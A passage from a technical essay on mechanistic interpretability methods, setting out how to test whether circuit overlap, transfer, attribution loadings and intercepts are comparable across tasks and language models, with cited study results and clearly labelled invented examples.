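Transfer needs testing in both directions because an average can hide a difference between them. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits for the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare tokens are larger and contain most of the edges that the others use. This explanation is plausible, particularly because the difference reversed in four of the five models on a subject–verb agreement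 task, where the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger.

### A control with two real mechanisms

High transfer is informative only if the test can detect a real difference. To check this, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the last token, or use only the last token to look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, knocking out attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and knocking out MLP blocks did the opposite.

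The researchers then ran the full procedure on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −5.6%, so the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct, but mechanisms in a large pretrained model might share more parts and be harder to tell apart.

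The result also depends on knocking out edges individually. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit uses any of them. When the researchers did this starting from the edges common to all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, because the extra edges restored much of the model. A transfer test that keeps these extra edges could make two incomplete circuits look interchangeable.

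### A shared core may be generic machinery

High overlap can also mislead. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

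Circuits were consistent within a task. With edge attribution patching, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an individual prompt. But the overlap between different tasks was also high, at 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of a tenth of the components. Treating overlap as evidence of a shared mechanism would therefore suggest that the model handles addition and science questions in much the same way.

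However, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. The components in these circuits matter for almost all the tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head gave 7.9 times as much attention to the beginning-of-text token as to the body of the prompt. Heads like this, known as attention sinks, appear in many models and probably don't carry out any particular task. The other two heads attended to relevant words whichever task the model was doing. The behaviour of all three heads is consistent with general-purpose components, but the researchers didn't analyse what the MLP blocks do.

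Addition was an exception. For each pair of tasks, the shared components and those exclusive to one circuit were ablated separately. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So component-level circuits can contain a task-specific mechanism, but an analyst can't assume that they do.

Smaller units have the opposite weakness. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's, but the task circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. Both would need careful selection to make good indicators, since few would take part on most prompts.

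Chance is too low a baseline for overlap in the configural test. An unrelated task is a more demanding baseline, because its circuit also contains the components that every task needs. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a study of how words in a prompt influence a model's predictions, uses a uniform random baseline for sets of 80 heads. Two random sets of that size from the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B would share about six. The heads found across all relations overlapped far more than that with the heads found for one family of word relations, but transfer between different families was negative in all three runs of a small test. Transfer within the same subtype of relation was positive, at 0.51 to 0.73.

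Even a task-specific component can work differently in two contexts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which a head in the IOI circuit keeps its general role but carries different internal signals for different prompt templates. A configural test therefore has to check more than whether the same head appears in both circuits.

### Matching components between models

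In separately trained models, a head's number within its layer does not indicate its function, because reordering the heads in a layer and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. The analyst therefore needs a rule for matching heads between models.

Matching by position is safest when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, since both started from the same weights. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares models by their attention profiles over the tokens of a text. A base model and its instruction-tuned version agreed at 0.97 on average, compared with 0.76 for models from different labs, with different data and tokenizers. Pythia models of the same size that differed only in training seed agreed at 0.82, but their profiles were longer, so this figure isn't directly comparable. These figures measure agreement between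 whole models, so they support matching by position after fine-tuning but don't prove that every head kept its role.

For separately trained models, the layer may still be informative. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways components might correspond: by function, position, time of development, relations to other components, and location in the space of weights or activations. To test two of these, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds each, at 16 points in training.

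Such heads emerged at almost the same time in every seed, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied much more, with heads in the smallest model tending to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The curves of attention over training correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. But any two curves that start low and rise during training will correlate strongly, so the similar timing is better evidence than these correlations. Trott notes that the study identified heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to predictions.

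Matching by function pairs components by their behaviour. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained copies of 26 small GPT-style architectures, using 50 seeds for most of them and five for the largest. They matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern over a set of prompts. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 for identical patterns, then averaged each head's best-match scores over all the other copies.

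In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in other deep models too. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores slightly without changing the trend. In deeper models, training with AdamW, an optimiser that limits the growth of the weights, made heads more stable with almost no loss in performance. Bali and colleagues also found that unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy.

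A cosine of 0.70 is low for attention patterns, because two heads can score higher while attending to different words. Suppose both heads give the first token a weight of 0.8 but put the remaining 0.2 on different words. Their patterns over three tokens are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), with a cosine of 0.94. Always pairing a head with its best match raises the figure further. The high scores in early and late layers may also come partly from redundancy. Bali and colleagues found that heads in those layers resemble one another within a single model, in which case almost any partner would look like a good match.

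An invariance test needs stricter matching. Each head should have exactly one partner, because one head can't serve as two indicators, and that partner should be a clearly better match than the second-best candidate. The analyst should also leave attribution scores out of the matching, because pairing the heads with the closest scores would make the two models look alike before the test began.

Models trained from different seeds may differ too much for any matching to work. In the Pythia-160m runs that He and colleagues studied, even the number of heads needed for IOI varied, so the heads could not be matched one to one. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads, which suggests comparing models at the residual stream instead. But they measured its stability with a different index from the one they used for heads, so the two results aren't in the same unit.

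The analyst can also match learned features by running both models on the same text and pairing features that are active in the same places. This allows a match even if one model spreads a function over two heads and the other uses one. But a separate algorithm has to learn the features for each model, and it may divide the same activity differently in each. Bali and colleagues point out that features can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without being a canonical set of concepts. If two features don't match, the cause may be a difference between the models or only a difference in how the algorithm divided their activity. Repeating the matching with features learned from another seed of the algorithm would help to distinguish these cases.

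### Comparing models without matching

Some questions don't require component matching. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studies subject–verb agreement in several languages and models. It compares two languages' patching scores head by head within each model, then compares only the resulting similarities across models. This can show that two models reuse heads across languages without matching the heads of one model to those of the other.

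Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. They first make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they measure how similar two models' hidden activations are by how well a linear transformation maps one set to the other. If the two models use different algorithms, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model. If they use the same algorithm, neither similarity should be consistently higher.

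The result is a score called congruity:

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each of the $n$ rounds has two comparisons, one starting from each model, and $s$ counts how often the model is closer to its own variant. Congruity is 0 if this happens every time ($s/n = 2$), 0.8 if it happens 60% of the time ($s/n = 1.2$), and 1 if it happens half the time ($s/n = 1$).

Sun and Toneva checked the congruity score on the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, which has known solutions. They hand-coded six solutions as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also gave some indication of how similar two algorithms were.

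On IOI, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found different IOI circuits in the two families, so this pattern was expected. But models in the same family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Comparing the same models on a second task, where the families are known to use the same algorithm, would help rule this out.

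The method avoids matching components, but it still requires a circuit for each model because the researcher has to know which components lie outside the circuit. An incomplete circuit would produce variants that no longer use the original algorithm. High congruity can support the assumption that two models share a mechanism, and the methods-as-indicators design can then compare their components as populations. High congruity does not supply indicators for a factor model.

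### When several circuits fit equally well

A context may have many correct circuits, although the comparisons so far treat it as having only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

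Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if several values fit the data equally well. Here the circuit is non-identifiable, because all 85 candidates have perfect accuracy. Some of them probably differ only by a superfluous connection, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Large models can't be searched exhaustively, but the last layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. The frequency-band results suggest that language models also have multiple valid circuits, since circuits with little overlap copied tokens equally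 well.

Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept several explanations if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. A researcher who only wants a small set of edges that copies tokens can therefore use any circuit that works. But finding a different working circuit for each of two tasks isn't enough to show that the tasks use different circuits, because the search may have picked different circuits from the same valid set.

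The components-as-indicators design can avoid some of this trouble. The analyst can choose one set of candidate components in advance, preferably using prompts excluded from the test, and score all of them in both contexts rather than select a separate circuit for each. A component's score may be noisy, but it doesn't depend on which of several routes a search algorithm happened to keep. Redundancy can still hide the importance of interchangeable heads.

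### A decision rule

For components within one model, the test should combine overlap with transfer:

1. Extract circuits from repeated pairs of prompt samples within each context, with the same settings and sample size throughout. Record the overlap of each pair and how much accuracy each circuit loses on the other sample's prompts. These values form the resampling null.
2. Measure the overlap between the two contexts. It passes if it is above the 5th percentile of the within-context overlaps, using the lower of the two contexts' percentiles.
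3. Run each context's circuit on the other context's prompts, keeping only the selected edges. Transfer passes if the loss of accuracy in both directions is no larger than the 95th percentile of the losses within a context, again using the more lenient of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an unrelated task that has comparable prompts and answers. If its circuit overlaps and transfers just as well, the shared components are probably generic machinery.

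| Overlap | Transfer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Same components; continue if the unrelated task differs |
| Fails | Passes | Probably interchangeable routes; continue with components found in most samples |
| Passes | Fails | Same components, possibly doing different work; configural invariance fails |
| Fails | Fails | Evidence of different mechanisms; configural invariance fails |

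If the rule allows the test to continue, the analyst fits the factor model to the chosen components and checks that the same ones have clear loadings in both contexts. When the indicators are methods, there is no circuit to transfer, so the decision depends on whether one factor fits in each context and every method loads on it. Between models, the overlap test applies only after the analyst has matched their components one to one. If no convincing match exists, it is better to use methods as indicators.

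One-way transfer counts as a failure under this rule, but it may result from a difference in circuit size, as in Pythia-1.4b. Before concluding that the mechanisms differ, the analyst should extract circuits with equal numbers of edges and repeat the transfer test. If the smaller circuit performs better on the other context's prompts once it has as many edges as the larger one, the original failure probably came from the cut-off.

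## Metric test: does a unit of score mean the same amount?

The metric test checks whether each method's score rises by the same amount per unit of importance in both contexts. Importance can't be observed directly, so the test compares the methods with one another. If importance varies twice as much across heads on geography as on grammar, the systematic part of every method's scores should too. If one method departs from the pattern the others share, either its loading differs between the two contexts or theirs do.

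### The ratio condition

The analyst first fits the one-factor model to each context separately, with the factor's mean set to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The real standard deviation in context $g$ is some unknown number $s_g$, and the fitted loadings absorb it:

$$\ell_{ig} = \lambda_{ig}\, s_g$$

Here $\lambda_{ig}$ is method $i$'s true loading, and $\ell_{ig}$ is the loading that the software reports. A method with a true loading of 0.5 has a fitted loading of 1 if importance has a standard deviation of 2. With three methods whose errors are unrelated, the fitted loading of method 1 follows from the covariances:

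$$\ell_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

The loadings of methods 2 and 3 cancel out, but $s_g$ doesn't, so we can recover from the data only the product of the true loading and the spread of importance.

Under metric invariance, $\lambda_i$ is the same in both contexts. Dividing one context's fitted loadings by the other's then gives

$$\frac{\ell_{i2}}{\ell_{i1}} = \frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the method, so the ratio has to be the same for all of them. Logarithms turn this into a statement about sums:

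$$\log \ell_{ig} = \log \lambda_i + \log s_g$$

In a table of the logarithms with a row for each method and a column for each context, every entry is a row effect plus a column effect, so moving from one column to the other adds the same number in every row. Statisticians say such a table has no interaction.

Estimated ratios are never exactly equal, so the analyst still needs the resampling null. If random halves of the grammar prompts give ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, then ratios of 2.0 and 2.1 between grammar and geography are compatible with invariance, but ratios of 2.0 and 1.0 are not.

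### An invented example

Suppose four attribution methods score the heads in two contexts, with these fitted loadings:

| Method | Context 1 | Context 2 | Ratio | Log, context 1 | Log, context 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 | −0.22 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| D | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

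One factor fits perfectly in each context, so the configural test passes. The metric test fails because of D. If all four methods had kept their loadings, all six covariances would have grown by the same factor, but the covariance of A and B quadruples, from 0.8 to 3.2, while the covariance of A and D only doubles, from 1.2 to 2.4.

The failure affects any claim about how importance is distributed. Importance is twice as spread out in context 2 as in context 1 when measured by A, B or C, but equally spread out in both when measured by D.

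### Which method changed?

It is tempting to conclude that D is at fault because it is outnumbered. But two accounts fit these data equally well:

| | D changed | A, B and C changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of importance, contexts 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| True loading of A | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| True loading of B | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 1.6 |
| True loading of C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 |
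| True loading of D | 1.2 and 0.6 | 1.2 and 1.2 |

Accounts in between are also possible. For example, the spread could have grown by a factor of 1.41, with the loadings of A, B and C rising by the same factor and D's falling to 0.71 of its old value. All these accounts imply the same covariances, so collecting more prompts or scoring more heads won't distinguish between them.

Software can hide the ambiguity by fixing one method's loading at 1 to set the factor's unit. The choice of this reference indicator affects which methods look faulty. With A as the reference in both contexts, D's loading falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the other loadings don't change. With D as the reference, A's loading rises from 0.83 to 1.67, B's from 0.67 to 1.33 and C's from 0.42 to 0.83, so an analyst would report three faulty methods instead of one.

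For the same reason, the analyst can't test a single method on its own. Making only A's loading equal across the contexts just defines the unit in context 2, so the model fits exactly as well as the configural one.

A majority of three to one is weak evidence if the three methods share a feature that could change all their loadings at once. For example, if only D is computed from the weights alone, a second model with logits twice as large would double the other three loadings. That explanation is at least as plausible as a change in D, and the analyst can check it by comparing the models' logits. The analyst also needs this kind of outside information to use partial invariance, which lets some loadings differ and keeps the rest equal.

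When components are the indicators, the arithmetic is the same but a failed test can mean something different. Suppose three name mover heads load 1, 0.6 and 0.4 on one prompt set and 2, 0.3 and 0.8 on another. Relative to the other two heads, the second head's loading has fallen to a quarter of what it was. That may be a real finding about the mechanism, but the researcher still can't compare how much engagement varies in the two sets without deciding which heads to trust.

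### Gradients and depth

Gradient methods are one of the first things to suspect when loadings differ, because they rely on a linear approximation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training does nothing to make a model close to linear.

Using logit differences doesn't solve this, because the model's internal computations are nonlinear too. When an attention head divides its attention between two words, the weight on the first follows the same S-shaped curve as a two-way probability. Suppose corruption lowers the input to that curve by 3 in both contexts. If the clean input is 3, the weight falls by 0.45, from 0.95 to 0.50, but the slope at the clean prompt predicts a drop of only 0.14. If the clean input is 1, the weight falls by 0.61 and the slope predicts 0.59. The gradient estimate is therefore 30% of the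 actual change in one context and 96% in the other. Gradient loadings will tend to be smaller on tasks where heads attend very sharply than on tasks where they attend loosely.

Méloux and colleagues found that edge attribution patching scores on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small generally had a lower mean and standard deviation than the exact effects. A method that underestimates every effect can still pass the metric test if it does so to the same degree in both contexts, for example with a loading of 0.5 in each.

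Depth makes this less likely. A signal from an early head passes through more attention patterns, MLP blocks and normalisation layers before reaching the output, so a linear approximation probably has more chances to go wrong. Direct logit attribution also depends on depth because it misses effects that pass through later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) compared direct effects with ablation effects for every layer of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers. Ablating early layers changed the output a lot, even though those layers had almost no direct effect on it.

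Loadings can differ between tasks because the important heads are at different depths, even if the method treats any given layer the same way on both tasks. Suppose direct logit attribution captures 90% of a late head's importance and 10% of an early head's. If the important heads are all late on grammar and all early on geography, the method's loading will be about 0.9 on grammar and 0.1 on geography. The analyst can check for this by estimating loadings separately for early and late layers, although in GPT-2 small that leaves only 72 heads in each half.

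### Normalisation layers

Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change in the correct token's logit when nothing else downstream reacts:

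$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{n}{n'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{n}{n'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

The divisor is $n$ before the ablation and $n'$ after it, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $n/n'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% shift in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution.

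The effect is smaller for logit differences, because they are usually smaller than the logits, but it still depends on the context. With the same head and divisors, a logit difference of 2 falls by 0.47 and one of 6 falls by 0.39. Part of this is a change in intercept, because removing a head with no direct effect can still shrink the residual stream and raise the logit difference.

The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero.

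### Self-repair

Other components can also make up for the loss of a head, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit. This self-repair lowers the loading of ablation and patching scores, because part of a component's contribution doesn't show up as a change in the output.

McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed. Around the middle of the network, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from attention layers that contributed more, and the rest from MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less when it was already reduced. At layer 23, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the downstream changes, but in early and very late layers it was only weakly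 related to the size of the direct effect.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small to individual heads. When the three main name mover heads were ablated on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, two heads that normally lower the predicted name's logit accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text rather than narrow tasks. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found some self-repair when they ablated many of the late heads, but the amount varied between heads and from token to token, and occasionally the output improved after the ablation. They estimate that normalisation alone offsets around 30%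 of a head's direct effect on average. This estimate is rough because they had to cap individual percentages at 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to follow simple rules.

In a factor model, differences in repair between heads that are unrelated to their importance add error to ablation scores. If the average amount of repair differs between contexts, the loading of the ablation scores also changes.

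*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that self-repair is more regular than it first appeared. The researchers studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much later units contributed at each step. Of 81 later units, 68 responded in proportion to the step, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two further steps with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

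According to Ahmad and colleagues, these 52 units already oppose the main neurons in the intact model, and removing the signal only releases that opposition. This helps the metric test, because compensation proportional to the damage lowers a loading but keeps the relation between score and importance linear. A backup that switched on only after severe damage would make the relation nonlinear, and no single loading would describe it. But the evidence comes mostly from one task, and the researchers chose the later units for their links to words about truth and falsity. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text, so the causes of self-repair also seem to vary with the setting.

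Two other studies add evidence that compensation responds to what a component computes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations of a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to the block's computation. Compensation depended on the block's content, not the disturbance's size. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures a head's repair by ablating a primary set of heads, then holding the candidate head fixed and recording how much further the output falls. Heads that became more important after the first ablation tended to be the ones doing the repair, with a positive correlation in 11 of 12 tests. An analyst could use this method to check whether two contexts have the same backups before comparing ablation scores.

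### Self-repair differs between models

The clearest evidence of unequal loadings comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ablated heads that copy the correct name on IOI in six Pythia models. The models were trained on the same data in the same order, so data can't explain any difference between them. Ablating ten heads in each model would do unequal damage, so the researchers chose heads to remove about the same direct contribution from each, roughly 0.8 logits. They then measured how much of that contribution was missing from the output on 2,000 new prompts.

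| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss as a share of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | −8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −28% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | −4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 54% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 68% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 68% |

In the three smaller models, the preference for the correct name was slightly stronger after the ablation, so judged by ablation score, these heads would seem unimportant or harmful. In the 12B model, heads with about the same direct contribution have clearly positive ablation scores. A researcher who compared only ablation scores might conclude that large models rely on copying heads and small ones don't.

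These percentages come from ablating groups of heads together, so they don't estimate loadings for single heads. But they suggest that the ratio between ablation scores and direct logit attribution changes a great deal with model size, which would fail the metric test. The pattern also appeared when Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The output then lost 55% of the missing contribution in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between.

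This is partly because the small model has more suppression that can be removed. In Pythia-410M, the heads that suppress the predicted name normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference. In Pythia-12B, they subtract only 0.2 logits, about 5% of the final difference.

Freezing the heads that compensate doesn't restore equal loadings across all the models. When Gupta and colleagues held both the suppressing heads and selected backup heads at their normal outputs, the loss rose to 91% of the removed contribution in Pythia-410M and 120% in Pythia-12B, which are much closer together than the earlier −8% and 68%. But it was 199% in Pythia-2.8B and 66% in Pythia-1.4B.

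It is also unclear which score has the unequal loading. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, when the model perfectly repairs its loss. If importance means what the output would lose without the head, the ablation scores are right and direct logit attribution has the unequal loading. The reverse is true if importance means what the head does in the intact model.

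### Checking loadings with graded interventions

An analyst can get some of the missing outside information by intervening in steps. Madsen and colleagues formulate a condition called agreement, which says that an attribution should predict the change in the output before anyone makes the intervention:

$$|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the largest error that the researcher will tolerate. To apply it, the analyst moves a component's activation 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way from its clean value to its corrupted one. If a unit of score has a constant meaning, the output should change by the same percentages of the score.

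Suppose a gradient method gives one head a score of −0.40 in both contexts. These results are invented:

| Size of step | Predicted change | Observed on grammar | Observed on geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| 75% | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.47 |
| 100% | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.80 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the score passes at every step size on grammar but only at the smallest step on geography. The gradient is accurate near the clean prompt in both contexts, but the full patch has twice the effect on geography that the score implies. Testing only the full patch would have revealed the discrepancy but not that curvature caused it.

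One head isn't enough to estimate a loading, so the analyst should repeat this for perhaps 20 heads per context, with a wide range of scores and a similar mix of early and late layers, then plot each method's scores against the observed effects of the full step. The slope of the line is the method's loading in logits. Predicting the scores from the observed effects is better than the reverse, because random errors in the predictor flatten the slope. The effects should be measured on different prompts from those that produced the scores.

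Comparing slopes across contexts could settle which method changed in the example with methods A to D. If A's slope is 1.0 in both contexts and D's falls from 1.2 to 0.6, D changed. If D's slope stays at 1.2 and A's doubles, A changed.

Agreement between predicted and observed changes is a stricter condition than metric invariance. A method that predicts half of the observed change in both contexts has equal loadings but fails the agreement test. Activation patching automatically passes that test at the full step when the prompts are the same, because its score is the observed change. The intermediate steps then test only whether the response is linear. Testing the loading for activation patching requires a different intervention, such as replacing the activation with its average.

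The steps have to be comparable too. Ahmad and colleagues argue that each standard ablation applies an uncontrolled dose. Suppose a component's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the activation by 2 and setting it to zero lowers it by 3, so if the response is linear, the zero-ablation score is 1.5 times the patching score. In another context, where the corrupted value is −1, patching lowers the activation by 4 and zero ablation still lowers it by 3, so the ratio is 0.75. At least one method's loading must therefore differ between the two contexts, even though neither method is in error.

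Strength can also change which components look important. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings of prompts for GPT-2 small, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. They found different components at different strengths, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. If the same nominal noise disturbs one model more than another, the analyst would be comparing the models at different effective strengths. Measuring each step as a share of the distance between clean and corrupted activations avoids that problem within a model. Between models, it may be better to match the direct contribution removed, as Gupta and colleagues did.

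Interventions are safest between the clean and corrupted values. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off beyond the corrupted value, and Madsen and colleagues warn that an intervention unlike anything that occurred in training mostly measures how the model extrapolates. Even a halfway point carries some risk for an attention head, because the average of two head outputs, each made of dozens of numbers, may be a combination that the head never produces. This is less of a concern for a single neuron, which probably takes many values between its two extremes on ordinary text.

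## Scalar test: does equal importance give an equal score?

If a method adds 0.25 to every score on geography and nothing on grammar, geography heads will look more important on average even when they aren't. The scalar test checks for such differences in the intercept, which is the score a component of zero importance would get. It tests whether the methods all imply the same change in average importance between tasks.

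### Comparing the implied shifts

When a method has the same loading and intercept in both contexts, the gap between its average scores is its loading times the shift in average importance. Dividing by the loading gives

$$\frac{\mu_{i2} - \mu_{i1}}{\lambda_i} = \alpha_2 - \alpha_1$$

Here $\mu_{ig}$ is method $i$'s average score in context $g$, $\lambda_i$ is its loading and $\alpha_g$ is the average importance. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the method, so every method has to imply the same shift.

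Suppose graded interventions have shown that D was the method whose loading changed. The analyst drops D and keeps A, B and C, whose true loadings are the same in both contexts. Their average scores, again invented, are:

| Method | Loading | Mean, context 1 | Mean, context 2 | Change | Implied shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
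| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

C's loading is half of A's, so the same rise of 0.5 implies twice the shift, and C fails the test even though the raw changes look consistent. Averaging all three implied shifts gives 0.67, which is a third too high if A and B are right.

As in the metric test, the data can't show which methods changed. C's intercept may have risen by 0.25. Alternatively, the true shift may be 1.0, in which case A's intercept fell by 0.5 and B's by 0.4. The two accounts fit equally well. The analyst also has to compare the disagreement with the resampling null, which is harder when loadings are small because they magnify errors. An error of 0.05 in C's change becomes 0.1 in its implied shift.

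The test can also miss a problem. If the intercepts of A, B and C rise by 0.3, 0.24 and 0.15, in proportion to their loadings, all three implied shifts increase by 0.3. The shifts still match, so the analyst mistakes the increase for greater importance. It therefore helps to know what commonly changes an intercept, and to measure intercepts directly where possible.

### Absolute values turn noise into score

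If researchers drop the signs of scores prompt by prompt, positive and negative noise can no longer cancel. For a component with no effect, whose score on each prompt is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the average absolute score is

$$E|x| = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s$$

A component that does nothing in either context still scores 0.08 in the one with noise of 0.1 and 0.24 in the one with noise of 0.3. Using more prompts doesn't help, because each prompt adds another positive number.

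Averaging before taking the absolute value reduces the false difference between the contexts. The noise in an average of $n$ independent prompts is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 prompts it falls to 0.01 and 0.03. The expected absolute scores fall to 0.008 and 0.024, and the difference between them falls from 0.16 to 0.016.

The bias mostly affects weak components:

| True effect | Mean absolute score, noise 0.1 | Mean absolute score, noise 0.3 |
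|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the larger noise, the first two components' scores differ by 0.11 instead of 0.3, so taking absolute values can lower a loading as well as raise an intercept. Subtracting 0.24 from every score wouldn't fix this, because it would reduce the strongest component's correct score of 1.00 to 0.76.

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps large positive and negative contributions from cancelling. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), which ranks heads to remove the least useful ones, calls the absolute value crucial for this reason, and *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) still uses it for the same reason. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but their gradient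 estimate averages absolute values instead. They use the estimate to decide which components to patch first, so an inflated score leads only to an unnecessary patch, but in a comparison between contexts it could produce a false conclusion.

Real effects do cancel. A head that adds 0.4 on half the prompts and subtracts 0.4 on the rest scores zero if the researcher averages first. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

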